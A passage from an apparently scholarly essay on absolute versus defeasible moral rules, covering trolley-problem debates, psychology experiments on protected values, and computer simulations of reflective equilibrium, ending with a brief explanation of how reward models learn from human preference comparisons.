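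Huemer recommends doing that. If a violation that is sure to happen has a finite weight, a risk of violation can have that weight multiplied by its probability. Suppose killing an innocent person counts for as much as saving 1,000 lives. A 4 per cent chance that the skier is innocent then counts for as much as 40 lives, so you may not shoot him to save ten. If the chance were half of one per cent, it would count for five, and you could shoot. With two such skiers, the combined weight would be ten and the lives saved would be 20, so you could shoot both, whether with one bullet or two. In this example, the duty that can be outweighed is stricter than the absolute rule with a 95 per cent threshold, which permits you to shoot when the chance that the skier is guilty is 96 per cent.

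An absolutist might reply that a judge intends to punish an innocent person when he frames a man he knows to be innocent, but not when he convicts on strong evidence. Huemer answers that the bomber who targets civilians could say something similar, since he needs the people in the city to die but doesn't need them to be innocent. His plan would work just as well if they were all soldiers. Defenders of double effect won't accept this excuse, because the bomber has good reason to believe his victims are innocent. But then they have to say how good a reason is needed, which is the original question about probability.

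The difference between the two judges still seems important. Someone could hold that it is always wrong to punish a person you know to be innocent, but also that a careful court may convict people while expecting to make some mistakes. The first claim would be an absolute rule, and it would forbid some of the acts Anscombe most wanted to forbid. But the court has to decide how much evidence is enough to convict, and the only sensible way to do so is to compare the harm of punishing innocent people with the harm of letting guilty people go.

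## The trolley problem and experiments on moral rules

The skiers, the hostage and the bomber are invented cases, and the arguments about them depend on how much we trust our judgements. If careful judgements about cases follow exact principles, someone who compares enough cases should be able to find the principles. Philosophers have been trying to do this since the 1960s with the trolley problem, a family of cases about killing one person to save five.

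### Foot's driver and judge

The British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compared a tram driver with a judge. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from a track where five men are working onto a track with one. In the judge's case, a mob will kill five hostages unless he finds the culprit for a crime. He doesn't know who did it, but he could frame an innocent man and have him executed. Foot thinks everyone would tell the driver to steer towards the one man, while most of us are appalled at the idea of framing someone. Corruption of the courts can't fully explain the difference, because it would be just as horrifying if a private citizen killed the man and passed him off as the criminal.

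Double effect explains the difference, since the judge needs the man to die and the driver doesn't. If the man on the track saves himself by finding a foothold in the tunnel wall, the driver won't climb down and kill him. Foot once found this explanation conclusive, but she gave it up because of a hospital case. Doctors could save five patients by making a certain gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom they can't move. They would only foresee his death, since it wouldn't help them save the five, yet making the gas still seems wrong. A defender of double effect can't reply that the good is too small to justify the harm, because the choice is between five lives and one, as it is in the tram case.

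Foot proposed instead that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge and the doctors would have to injure one person to help others. In another case, doctors have only enough of a drug for one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. They are choosing whom to help, and Foot thought they should help the five.

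Foot had treated it as obvious that the drug should go to the five patients. Anscombe disagreed in a short reply in the same journal. She saw nothing wrong with giving the whole dose to the one patient, and argued that none of the five could complain of being wronged, since the drug went to someone who needed it.

### Thomson's switch, loop and footbridge

In *The Trolley Problem*, the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) raised a different difficulty. Suppose the driver has fainted and you are standing beside a switch. If you throw it, the trolley will turn and kill one man. If you don't, you will have let the five die, but you won't have killed them, since you weren't driving. Foot's principle seems to forbid you to throw the switch, but Thomson thought you may. She also thought that a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients, though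 the surgeon too has to choose between killing one and letting five die.

To test the principle that one should kill fewer people rather than more, Thomson supposes that the surgeon poisoned the five patients himself, hoping to inherit their money, and has now repented. If they die, he will have killed five people, and if he takes the organs, he will have killed only one. He still may not operate. Thomson concludes that knowing which of two acts is worse doesn't always settle which of them you may do.

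A Kantian might say that the surgeon uses the visitor merely as a means. Thomson suggests testing for this by imagining that the one person vanishes just before you act. The surgeon could no longer save his patients, but you could still save the five by turning the trolley. She then changes the track so that the siding loops back towards the five. The trolley would come round and hit them if the man on the siding weren't heavy enough to stop it, so you now need him there. Thomson thinks you may still turn the trolley, because a bit of extra track can't make a major moral difference. She admits that some people feel more uneasy about the loop, but she uses a general belief about what could matter to set aside that reaction to the case.

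Her own proposal was that you may make something that already threatens five people threaten one person instead, as long as your means don't infringe a serious right of his. The surgeon can't appeal to this, because organ failure threatens his patients and he doesn't redirect it to the visitor. The proposal also doesn't permit you to save the five by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, because pushing someone off a bridge infringes his rights even if he lands unhurt. Throwing a switch doesn't in itself infringe anyone's rights.

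Thomson had to revise the proposal almost at once. In one case, the large man is leaning on a handrail, and you could make him fall by wobbling it. Wobbling a handrail doesn't infringe anyone's rights, so she specified that your means include everything you have to bring about for the plan to work, such as toppling the man. In another case, a bystander can work the switch only by using the one man's nail file without permission. Other people told Thomson that the bystander may do this, so she allowed that infringing a trivial right doesn't matter.

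That left open which rights are serious. Suppose a mayor has invited hospital patients to picnic on a disused track and guaranteed that no trolley will ever use it. A trolley is now heading for five workmen on the main line, and the mayor could switch it onto the disused track, where one patient is sitting at the picnic table. Thomson thought he clearly may not turn the trolley, and she was greatly surprised that some people disagreed.

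*Case Study 2* (2007), a seminar handout that matches each principle with a counterexample, quotes a case from *Morality, Mortality*, by the American philosopher Frances Kamm, that causes more trouble for the proposal. The five are sitting on a large turntable in the path of a trolley that nobody can redirect. You can swing them out of the way, but the turntable will hit a bystander and kill him. If you may do this, Thomson was wrong to claim that redirecting the existing threat is the only permissible way to save five people when one will die as a result, because the trolley never threatens the bystander.

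### Thomson changes her mind

In 2008 Thomson gave up the judgement that had started her inquiry. She imagined a bystander with a third option, turning the trolley onto a track where he himself is standing. He has no duty to sacrifice his life, but she argued that if he won't do so to save the five, he may not sacrifice the workman's life instead. Most of us wouldn't turn the trolley on ourselves if we could, so we can't decently turn it on someone else when that is the only alternative to letting the five die. Even a bystander who would have sacrificed himself may not turn it on the workman, because the workman hasn't agreed to die. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, the trolley problem then turns out not to be a problem. Neither the bystander nor the surgeon may kill one person to save five, and Foot's principle can explain both verdicts.

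Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, objects that what you would be willing to suffer shows something about your character but not about whether the act is right. If blackening someone else's toenail were the only way to save five people, you should do it even if you are too selfish to blacken your own. Similarly, a president who dodged the draft when young may be right to introduce one. Shaver would even let a bystander who is too frightened to sacrifice himself turn the trolley on the workman, because letting five people die would be worse.

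Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, thinks you may put a shield around the five even if you know that the trolley will bounce off it towards someone who hasn't agreed to the risk, and even if you wouldn't do it were the trolley to bounce towards you instead. She also thinks the other person may protect himself by sending the trolley back. If she is right, an act can be permissible even though its victim has no duty to accept it.

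She also argues that returning to Foot's principle leaves part of the problem unsolved. Suppose the driver can't steer, and can avoid running over the five only by pressing a button that topples a man from a bridge. If he does nothing, he kills the five. In 2008 Thomson held that you must not kill five if you can kill one instead, which implies that he should press the button. Kamm thinks he may not press it. In her view, whether a killing is permissible usually depends on how the person comes to kill, not on whether he would otherwise have killed people or let them die.

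Kamm's refinements show how hard it is to state a principle of this kind. Suppose a trolley is heading for eight people. You can turn it left, where it will kill one man, or right, where it will disconnect a machine you own that is keeping five others alive. Kamm thinks you should turn it right, and so let five people die to avoid killing one. Yet she also thinks you may turn a trolley away from five people and kill one. She tentatively suggests that people in the path of a trolley have a complaint about being hit, while people on your machine have no complaint if you stop lending it to them. She adds that the people on the track may have such a complaint even if the wind set the trolley moving and nobody treated them unjustly. It is hard to tell when someone has such a complaint without first deciding whether you may turn the trolley.

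### Progress or patching?

Kamm compares the cases with scientific experiments, which are artificial because they have to separate factors that normally occur together. On this view, philosophers have made progress. They now know that neither counting deaths nor asking what the agent intends is enough to explain all the verdicts, and very few people have ever thought that the surgeon may operate. A defender also doesn't need an exact formula. Thomson thought it a mistake to look for precision in ideas such as "the same threat". It would be enough if, whenever we can't tell whether the principle applies, we also can't tell whether the act is permissible.

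The principles get longer as the cases multiply. With enough clauses, someone can fit a principle to any list of verdicts, even those of Nye's slaveholder. We have more reason to believe a principle if it also explains why the verdicts are right, but Thomson admitted that it wasn't clear to her why there should be a special permission to redirect threats. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, which rejects her later view, concedes that no solution is uncontroversial.

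The critic's better point is that philosophers disagree about the verdicts themselves. Anscombe disputed Foot's verdict about the drug, Thomson's acquaintances disputed hers about the mayor, and Thomson later disputed her own about the switch. Anyone who seeks reflective equilibrium should be ready to revise verdicts, as Thomson did. But a verdict revised to fit a principle is no longer independent evidence for that principle.

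Ross would have expected these proposals to fail, because each tried to give a rule for when killing is permissible all things considered, and he thought no rule could do this. None of the cases casts doubt on his claim that harming someone always counts against an act. Thomson's view in 1985 resembled his, because she suspected that the bystander wrongs the workman by turning the trolley, even though turning it is permissible. Particularists can also cite the failed proposals in their favour, but decades of failure to find a formula are weak evidence that none exists.

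These examples support absolutism less than the surgeon's case alone suggests. If you may throw the switch, a rule against knowingly causing an innocent person's death has exceptions, although a rule against intending such a death could still be absolute, at least until we consider the loop case. Threshold deontologists can also accept the verdict about the surgeon, and Foot expressly declined to say that we may never injure one person to help others.

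### When people say "never"

Most people who hold an absolute rule have never tested it on a series of cases. Psychologists have tried to find out what happens when they do. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, studied values that people say they would not sacrifice for any benefit. They ran seven experiments with 46 to 63 participants each, mostly students.

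In the first, an interviewer read out 13 actions, such as cutting down an old forest or buying clothes made by children. Participants said whether each was unacceptable whatever the benefits, and on average they said 57 per cent were. The interviewer then asked them to imagine a benefit that would make each of these acceptable, and they did so for about half. One action, doctors taking organs from dying patients without consent, was close to Thomson's case of the surgeon. Sixty-four per cent of participants said it was never acceptable, and 59 per cent of those then thought of an exception.

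Thinking of an exception often didn't change the answer. In the first experiment, participants withdrew only about a tenth of their absolute judgements. In a later one, participants gave up 17 absolute judgements after being asked for an exception, but in 16 other cases they described an exception and still said that no benefit could ever be great enough. Participants also didn't generalise from some items to others. Among those who had to look for exceptions to half the items, the share of absolute answers fell from 48 to 34 per cent on those items and stayed almost the same on the rest.

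Some of these people may have meant "never" as a guide rather than a standard, much as Hare recommended. Baron and Leshner offered 50 participants the answer that justified exceptions exist but people can't recognise them, so it is best never to act on them. Participants chose it in only 9 per cent of cases. In 28 per cent they said the action was unacceptable as a general rule but we should make exceptions if we are sure enough. In 38 per cent they said they couldn't imagine any situation in which the action would be acceptable.

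Another experiment made protected values conflict. Participants imagined being president and having to cut one of two programmes, such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species. In about two-thirds of the cases where they had said that both values were protected, they still didn't call it immoral to cut one to spare the other. They said that such choices can always be avoided in 23 per cent of cases with two protected values, compared with 12 per cent of cases with none. Donagan argued that innocent people never face a conflict between absolute duties, and some of these participants seem to have hoped that this was true.

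Baron and Leshner also studied the problem of risk. Participants acted as regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat, which might reduce child malnutrition but might also kill a few people or wipe out a species. The table gives the percentage of decisions to approve the wheat when the benefit was certain. The last column covers people who had said that the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or that it was unacceptable even if it did none.

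| Chance of the harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People with a protected value were much more cautious, but many of them accepted a small enough risk. Baron and Leshner acknowledge that they may have treated one chance in ten million as no chance at all. An absolutist who ignores probabilities below some threshold would do the same. Such an absolutist would find it harder to explain Baron and Leshner's last experiment, which varied the number of harms from one to 125. Participants with protected values were more willing to accept a risk when the number was low, even though a rule against killing any dolphin in a net forbids killing one just as it forbids killing 125.

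Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held". That seems fair for values about dolphins and old paintings, but may not be true of those about murder or betrayal. Participants may also have taken the request to reconsider as a hint to change their answers. Lim and Baron found protected values with the same general features in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, so the tendency to say "never" isn't limited to American students.

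### What a change of mind can prove

Counterexamples can also weaken belief in a utilitarian rule. In 2015 the psychologists Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel gave a dilemma to people who had strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle. The principle required them to do what would produce the most good, which the great majority of people refuse to do in that dilemma. Afterward the participants believed the principle less, and the change persisted. Sidgwick's critics have long argued from such counterexamples, and the experiments suggest that ordinary people find the argument persuasive.

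Whether they should is a separate question, because irrelevant things also change people's minds. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which people read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts. People who read about pushing a man to his death before they read about the switch tended to judge flipping the switch more harshly. Professional philosophers were as susceptible as everyone else, and the order also influenced which general principles they accepted afterwards. In a second study, in 2015, the effect was no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the question, or when the researchers made people stop and think about other versions of the case.

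Even so, a majority of professional philosophers favour the same verdict in each case. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 63 per cent accepted or leaned towards throwing the switch and 13 per cent towards leaving it alone. On the footbridge, 22 per cent favoured pushing the man and 56 per cent opposed it. More respondents also favoured generalism about moral principles than particularism. But a majority for each verdict doesn't supply a principle that explains both, and many philosophers who gave the same answer would give different reasons for it.

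People are often better at handling exceptions than at stating them. Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and their colleagues asked participants when it is acceptable to jump a queue, and found that the answers varied with the circumstances in ways the researchers could partly model. Most of us would let a customer go to the front to ask for a missing spoon, but not to order lunch. Nobody taught us that exception, but we seem to understand what queues are for. This fits Väyrynen's suggestion that whatever explains a rule also explains its exceptions, and is some evidence that people treat the rule about queues as defeasible.

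If people stop saying "never" after hearing a counterexample, that isn't evidence that every rule is defeasible, because their new belief may be wrong. They may have corrected a careless generalisation, or they may have given up a sound rule because of a clever story, as Anscombe feared. An experiment can record the change, but only a moral argument can show which of these happened.

Experiments can still affect how much we trust the premises of such an argument. Nobody thinks that the order in which you read two stories affects whether you may kill someone, so when the order changes people's verdict on a case, at least one of the verdicts is mistaken. In the 2012 study, the order also changed people's opinions of the principles, so the same doubt applies if we rely on general principles instead, as Singer and other critics of intuitions about cases might suggest.

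## Do different reasoners reach the same principles?

The order in which people read two stories can change both their verdicts and the principles they accept afterwards, so neither is a safe standard for correcting the other. In reflective equilibrium, the method Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), people can revise both their verdicts and their principles. Rawls asked whether this method would lead everyone to the same principles, but declined to speculate.

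### From logic to ethics

The idea came from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who asked in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) what justifies a rule of inference. He answered that we justify rules by the inferences we accept, and inferences by the rules. We amend a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circle was virtuous.

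Rawls applied the method to ethics. In outline, you:

1. Collect your considered judgements.
2. Look for a few principles that would yield those judgements.
3. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, revise whichever you find less credible on reflection.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the principles and judgements fit together.

The judgements, like intuitions, can be about general principles as well as particular cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls as saying that people have them "at all levels of generality".

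A fit between someone's principles and judgements proves little by itself. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett pointed out in 1980 that a gambler may believe that tails is "due" after five heads, and may also accept a general rule that supports this belief. His rule fits his inferences, but both are wrong. Philosophers call this kind of fit narrow reflective equilibrium. Wide reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels developed in the 1970s, also requires your principles and judgements to fit your background theories, such as those about psychology, society and the reliability of your judgements. If the gambler accepts probability theory, he has to give up his rule to reach wide equilibrium.

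Nye's slaveholder could reach a narrow equilibrium, since all his judgements and the principle behind them depend on race. To reach a wide one, he would have to reconcile them with the biology of race and with what he knows about how people come to hold beliefs that profit them. This would push him strongly to revise his views, but only if he accepts the biology and admits that profit may have influenced what he believes.

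### Why critics expect disagreement

Suppose one person starts out sure that you may lie to a murderer to protect his intended victim, and another starts out sure that lying is always wrong. Each removes the contradictions from her own views. The first ends up with a rule against lying that has exceptions and the second with an absolute one, and the method gives neither a reason to change her mind.

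Singer made this kind of objection in 1974, soon after Rawls's book appeared. Richard Brandt, another utilitarian, complained that the method "seems to amount to no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices", and argued that confidence in a judgement doesn't make it credible. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 that a good method should bring rational people who follow it perfectly towards the same view, and that this one needn't do so if they start from different judgements. They suggested starting only from judgements a person is already justified in holding. That would exclude many prejudices, but we would first have to explain what justifies those judgements, which is much of what people wanted the method to do.

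Other critics, including Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson, argue that people could diverge during the process, because the result may depend on the order in which they make revisions or on which of several permissible revisions they choose. Suppose a woman believes that lying is always wrong but hasn't considered bluffing at cards or lying to a murderer. If she considers the murderer first, she may decide that the rule has exceptions and count the bluff as another. If she considers the bluff first, she may decide that a move in a game isn't really a lie. Her rule then still has no exceptions when she comes to the murderer, and she may be confident enough in it to tell him the truth.

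The charge of conservatism is partly unfair, as Beisbart and Brun show in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (2024). A method that gave our starting judgements no weight would let us pick any consistent theory and then agree with everything it implies. We might also change the subject, since a theory on which promises have no moral force, for example, could hardly count as a theory of promises. But this argument justifies giving our starting judgements only a little weight, and Brandt's complaint is that reflective equilibrium gives them too much.

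### Putting a number on fit

For decades, neither side could test its claims, because nobody had said exactly how to trade a simpler principle against a judgement one would like to keep. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, proposed a formal model that a computer can run. It starts with a fixed pool of sentences about some topic and a list of the valid arguments that connect them. The reasoner accepts some sentences, rejects others and may have no opinion about the rest. Her theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same pool, which the model calls principles. A score measures how good her position is:

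*Z* = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness

The weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1, and each of the other terms is at most 1.

**Account** measures how well the theory matches her present judgements. She gets a penalty of 1 for each judgement that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each thing the theory implies on which she has no opinion. Then

account = 1 − (total penalty ÷ number of sentences)²,

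where a sentence and its negation count as one.

**Systematicity** rewards a theory that implies a lot from a few principles:

systematicity = 1 − ((number of principles − 1) ÷ number of sentences the theory implies)²

The principles themselves count among the sentences that the theory implies. A theory with a single principle therefore always scores 1.

**Faithfulness** measures how much of her starting point she has kept:

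faithfulness = 1 − (starting judgements dropped or reversed ÷ number of sentences)²

She loses nothing here by forming new opinions.

She keeps her judgements fixed and chooses the theory that scores best, then keeps that theory fixed and chooses the judgements that score best, and repeats the two steps. If two options tie, the program picks one at random. Each change improves the score and there are finitely many positions, so the process always stops. It may stop before reaching the best position overall, because getting there may require changing the theory and the judgements at the same time. Beisbart and colleagues say that she is in full reflective equilibrium if no position would score higher and her judgements are exactly what her theory implies.

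### The switch case in the model

In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) illustrates the model with four sentences about killing one person to save five:

- **Judge:** a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages.
- **Switch:** a bystander may turn the trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
- **Bridge:** a bystander must not push a man off the bridge to save the five.
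- **Strict rule:** you must let five people die if saving them requires killing one.

The strict rule implies Judge and Bridge but contradicts Switch. The reasoner starts by accepting the first three sentences and has no opinion about the strict rule. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

At the first step she adopts the strict rule as her theory. It contradicts one of her judgements, for a penalty of 1, and she hasn't yet accepted the rule itself, for a penalty of 0.3. Her account score is therefore

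1 − (1.3 ÷ 4)² = 0.894.

At the second step, she accepts the strict rule as one of her judgements and reverses her verdict about the switch, so everything now fits together. The table compares these positions with one in which she keeps all three verdicts and lists each as a separate principle.

| Position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule adopted, verdicts unchanged | 0.894 | 1 | 1 | 0.942 |
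| Strict rule adopted, verdict on the switch reversed | 1 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.994 |
| All three verdicts kept as a list | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.913 |

No further change improves on 0.994, so the process stops, and she is in full equilibrium.

Reversing the verdict about the switch lowers her score by only 0.006 points, because faithfulness has so little weight. Keeping the list lowers it by almost 0.09. The list would score higher than the strict rule only if faithfulness counted for more than four times as much as systematicity.

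The reasoner reaches the same conclusion Thomson did in 2008, that the bystander may not turn the trolley. This isn't independent support for Thomson, since Freivogel took the sentences from a reconstruction of her article. The result also depends on which principles the reasoner can choose from. Suppose we add a fifth sentence, a principle that permits redirecting a threat but forbids framing or pushing people, as Thomson intended her 1985 proposal to do. It implies all three verdicts and contradicts the strict rule. The reasoner would adopt it at the first step, keep all her initial judgements and finish with a perfect score of 1, whatever the weights.

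The formula doesn't penalize such a principle for being much more complicated than the strict rule, because it counts principles and ignores their length. Even one of Kamm's principles, with all its refinements, would count as one. Beisbart and colleagues suggest leaving overcomplicated principles out of the pool. Somebody then has to decide in advance which principles are too complicated, and in this example that decision determines whether the strict rule wins.

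### Thousands of imaginary reasoners

Freivogel then ran the model on 13,000 pools of seven sentences with no content, connected by randomly generated arguments. Each pool had two random sets of starting judgements, which made 26,000 set-ups. Of these, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those, or 77 per cent, led to only one. So a reasoner who reaches full equilibrium usually could not have reached a different one from the same starting point.

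The same reasoner can sometimes reach different principles, because principles can tie. In an example from Beisbart and colleagues, a reasoner has five judgements and can choose between two incompatible principles. Each principle implies three of the judgements, contradicts a fourth and implies nothing about the fifth. The principles do equally well, so she chooses between them at random, and her choice determines which of her judgements she keeps.

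Two reasoners with different starting points agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each reasoner had exactly one possible result, and the two results were identical in 648 of those pairs (27 per cent). Freivogel thinks this is respectable for random starting points, but expects complete agreement to be rarer with a third or fourth reasoner.

Requiring identical results is a strict test, so he also counted compatible ones, which two people could combine without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7 per cent at the start to 31 per cent at the end. Of the pairs that began compatible, 17 per cent ended in conflict. This happened when every theory that fitted both sets of judgements was so unsystematic that the two reasoners chose different, simpler ones.

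Part of the rise in compatibility has little to do with growing agreement. In the model, a pair counts as incompatible if either reasoner's starting judgements imply a contradiction, so one reasoner can make the pair compatible just by resolving her own contradictions. A pair also counts as compatible if one reasoner has no opinion where the other has a firm one. The similarity of the two sets of judgements, measured separately on a scale from 0 to 1, rose more modestly, from an average of 0.46 to 0.57.

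Some critics fear that the method could justify anything. To test this, Freivogel tried every set of starting judgements that didn't contain both a sentence and its negation, which came to 2,186 sets for each of 30 pools. In the median pool, 870 of these sets led to full equilibrium, with only 22 different outcomes, so the method rules out most positions. But in all 30 pools, every sentence was accepted in at least one of those outcomes and rejected in another. If the sentences had been about ethics, every moral claim would have been rejected by some reasoner in full equilibrium.

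Freivogel repeated the simulations with other weights. Three of his five settings show the pattern:

| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Pairs with identical results | Compatible pairs, start and end | Median number of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 18% to 57% | 16 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 7% to 31% | 22 |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 13% to 23% | 55 |

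The starting figures differ because he counted only the pairs that reached full equilibrium, and different weights let different pairs through.

In the last row, where faithfulness to the starting point counts for much more than having a systematic theory, reasoners agree less and reach more than twice as many outcomes as in the middle row. Brandt's complaint is therefore reasonable if faithfulness has a large weight, but much weaker if the weight is small. Beisbart and colleagues had argued that nobody could settle whether the method is too conservative without first specifying the weights.

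Nobody has shown which weights are right. Freivogel chose his main setting because it often led to full equilibrium. That was sensible for getting results to study, but it gives moral philosophers no reason to adopt the setting. Ross thought being faithful to our convictions mattered more than having a tidy system, while Sidgwick wanted a few precise axioms. Reasoners who disagree about the weights can each follow the method correctly and reach different theories. Giving systematicity more weight would produce more agreement, but partly because it leaves fewer theories to choose from, so everyone could agree on a simple theory that is false.

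### Ten people who start with the same rule

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a different model to test whether people who share a starting point will stay in agreement. In it, ten simulated reasoners consider one case at a time, much as philosophers do with trolley problems. Each case has five features, each present or absent, which makes 32 possible cases.

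A principle in this model consists of a central case and a tolerance, which limits how many features another case may lack or add and still fall under the principle. The central case is much like a casuist's paradigm. The reasoner has intuitions about whether the principle should cover some cases. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the reasoner can change the central case, change the tolerance, ignore the intuition or postpone the case.

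When the ten reasoners began with different principles, they ended with close to ten different principles on average. They often diverged even when they all began with the same one. They diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each conflict between an intuition and the principle was another chance to respond differently. Reasoners who usually adjusted the tolerance agreed more than those who usually changed the central case, because there are fewer ways to loosen or tighten a principle than to replace its central case.

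The ten reasoners mostly stayed in agreement only when they started with the same principle, considered the cases in the same order, responded to conflicts in the same ways and agreed about which features matter most. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried giving the intuitions a common pattern, so that the reasoners felt a case should fall under the principle only if it had a certain feature. This helped them agree when few of the cases came with intuitions, but made no noticeable difference once more than about a tenth of them did.

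These results look worse for the method than Freivogel's, but the models measure different things. Baumgaertner and Lassiter started everyone with the same principle, so people could only stay together or move apart, whereas Freivogel's reasoners began with random differences and could move closer. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also counted how many different principles the group ended with, so two people counted as disagreeing even if they differed about only one case.

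A more serious difficulty is that once a reasoner in their model has accepted or rejected a case, every later version of her principle has to respect that decision. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this rule to ensure that each person reaches equilibrium, but it also gives early decisions a lasting influence that Goodman and Rawls would not have allowed. Under this rule, Thomson could not have changed her mind about the bystander. The simulations show that order matters a great deal when verdicts are final, but they don't measure its effect on people who reconsider.

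### What the simulations leave out

Real moral thinking involves far more than seven sentences. The philosopher Tanja Rechnitzer needed more than a hundred to apply reflective equilibrium to a principle about taking precautions against uncertain dangers. If a person can accept, reject or leave open each of a hundred sentences, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible positions, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, too many for any computer to search. Freivogel expects larger pools of sentences to produce more ties and therefore more outcomes.

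The sentences in his pools also have no content and are all equally important, so a reasoner loses as much by giving up "murder is wrong" as by giving up a verdict about a looped track. People hold some judgements much more firmly than others, and those who follow Rawls's method rely on this difference to decide which judgements to revise. If most people hold the same few judgements very firmly, they might agree more than the random reasoners did. Beisbart and colleagues say that such differences would be easy to add to the model, and that they left them out to keep it simple.

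The reasoners don't talk to each other in either model. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people who exchanged their principles and verdicts would agree sooner and more often. Judges do something like this when they follow precedent, since one court's decision limits what the next can decide. A teacher who tells students the accepted verdict on a thought experiment also brings them closer to agreement. But this kind of influence makes agreement weaker evidence. If thirty students accept a verdict because their teacher announced it, their agreement adds no support beyond the teacher's own judgment.

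The most important limit of Freivogel's model for the dispute between absolute and defeasible principles is that a theory accounts for a judgement only if the judgement follows deductively from it. "Never lie" implies that you may not lie to the murderer, but Ross's principle that lying always counts against an act implies no verdict about him. In the model, Ross's principle therefore explains nothing about that case, because it doesn't specify what else counts or how much.

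A follower of Ross could add the missing premise, for example "the threat to your friend outweighs the lie". Together with his principle, this might imply that you should lie. But he would need another such premise for each new case, and each one he counted as a principle would reduce his score for systematicity. An absolute rule would usually score better because of how the model defines a good explanation, so its higher score is not evidence that it is true.

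Beisbart and colleagues suggest that a later version could include arguments whose premises support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Horty's defaults would be one way to do this. Until someone builds and tests such a model, the simulations can't show whether careful people would settle on absolute or defeasible rules.

### Does justification have to lead everyone to one answer?

Beisbart and Brun think critics are wrong to demand a single result. Two people can have good reasons for incompatible beliefs because they have different evidence or interpret the same evidence differently. Even if they share all their evidence, their standards may not determine which theory is better. Physicists, for example, have several rival accounts of what happens when someone measures a quantum system. Each does better than the others by some standards and worse by others, but we wouldn't conclude that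 physicists need a new theory of justification.

This is a good answer to the charge that the method is useless unless everybody agrees. A detective can be justified in suspecting the butler while a colleague with different evidence is justified in suspecting the cook. But if the culprit acted alone, both detectives know that at most one of them is right, and they can look for more evidence. In ethics, it is harder to say what people who disagree should look for, because much of the evidence consists of the judgements they disagree about. A pluralist about justification still has to say whether a moral disagreement has a right answer that someone has missed. Some philosophers, such as Michael Smith, think there are moral truths only if fully rational people would agree about them. On that view, permanent disagreement among such people would be evidence that there are no moral truths.

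Disagreement wouldn't be evidence that moral rules have exceptions, though, because careful people can reject an absolute rule that is true. The matter would still be unsettled if everyone agreed, since they could all share the same prejudice.

Freivogel, like Beisbart and Brun, mentions a further step that the simulations leave out. T. M. Scanlon and Folke Tersman have argued that learning that someone else has reached a different equilibrium gives you something new to take into account. You may find that she considered a case you overlooked, or that one of you relied on a false background theory. If you find no such mistake, Sidgwick's test of agreement still applies, so you can't be certain of your principle, though you may be justified in keeping it for now.

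## What AI systems learn from human judgements

The companies that build AI systems start with real judgements, unlike Freivogel's imaginary reasoners, who started with judgements about sentences that had no content. The companies pay people to compare answers, including answers about right and wrong, and train a system on the results. The system then has to respond to questions that nobody has judged, and its responses are evidence of which rules, if any, it learned.

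### From comparisons to a score

These systems are large language models, which first learn to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then use learning from human feedback, often alongside written principles. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual procedure:

1. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving every answer a score.
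3. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores.

The second stage usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. If *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the probability that a person prefers A is

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ).

Suppose a man with a knife asks a woman where her flatmate is, and she asks an AI system whether she may lie to him. Two possible answers are that she may (A) and that lying is always wrong (B). If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.6, *d* is 1.4 and *P* is about 0.80. Training works backwards from people's choices, so if 80 out of 100 people choose A, it adjusts the scores until they differ by about 1.4.

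If all 100 choose A, no finite difference between the two scores fits perfectly, so training keeps pushing them apart until the developers stop it. The formula treats unanimity as a very strong preference and cannot separately record that people consider a rule absolute. A reward model could still score every answer that breaks a rule below every answer that keeps it, but it would have to learn this from comparisons of particular answers.

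In the third stage, the reward model scores many answers that no person has read. Developers usually penalise the language model for giving answers too different from those it would have given at the start of this stage, partly because the scores become unreliable for answers unlike the ones people compared.

### Many rules fit the same judgements

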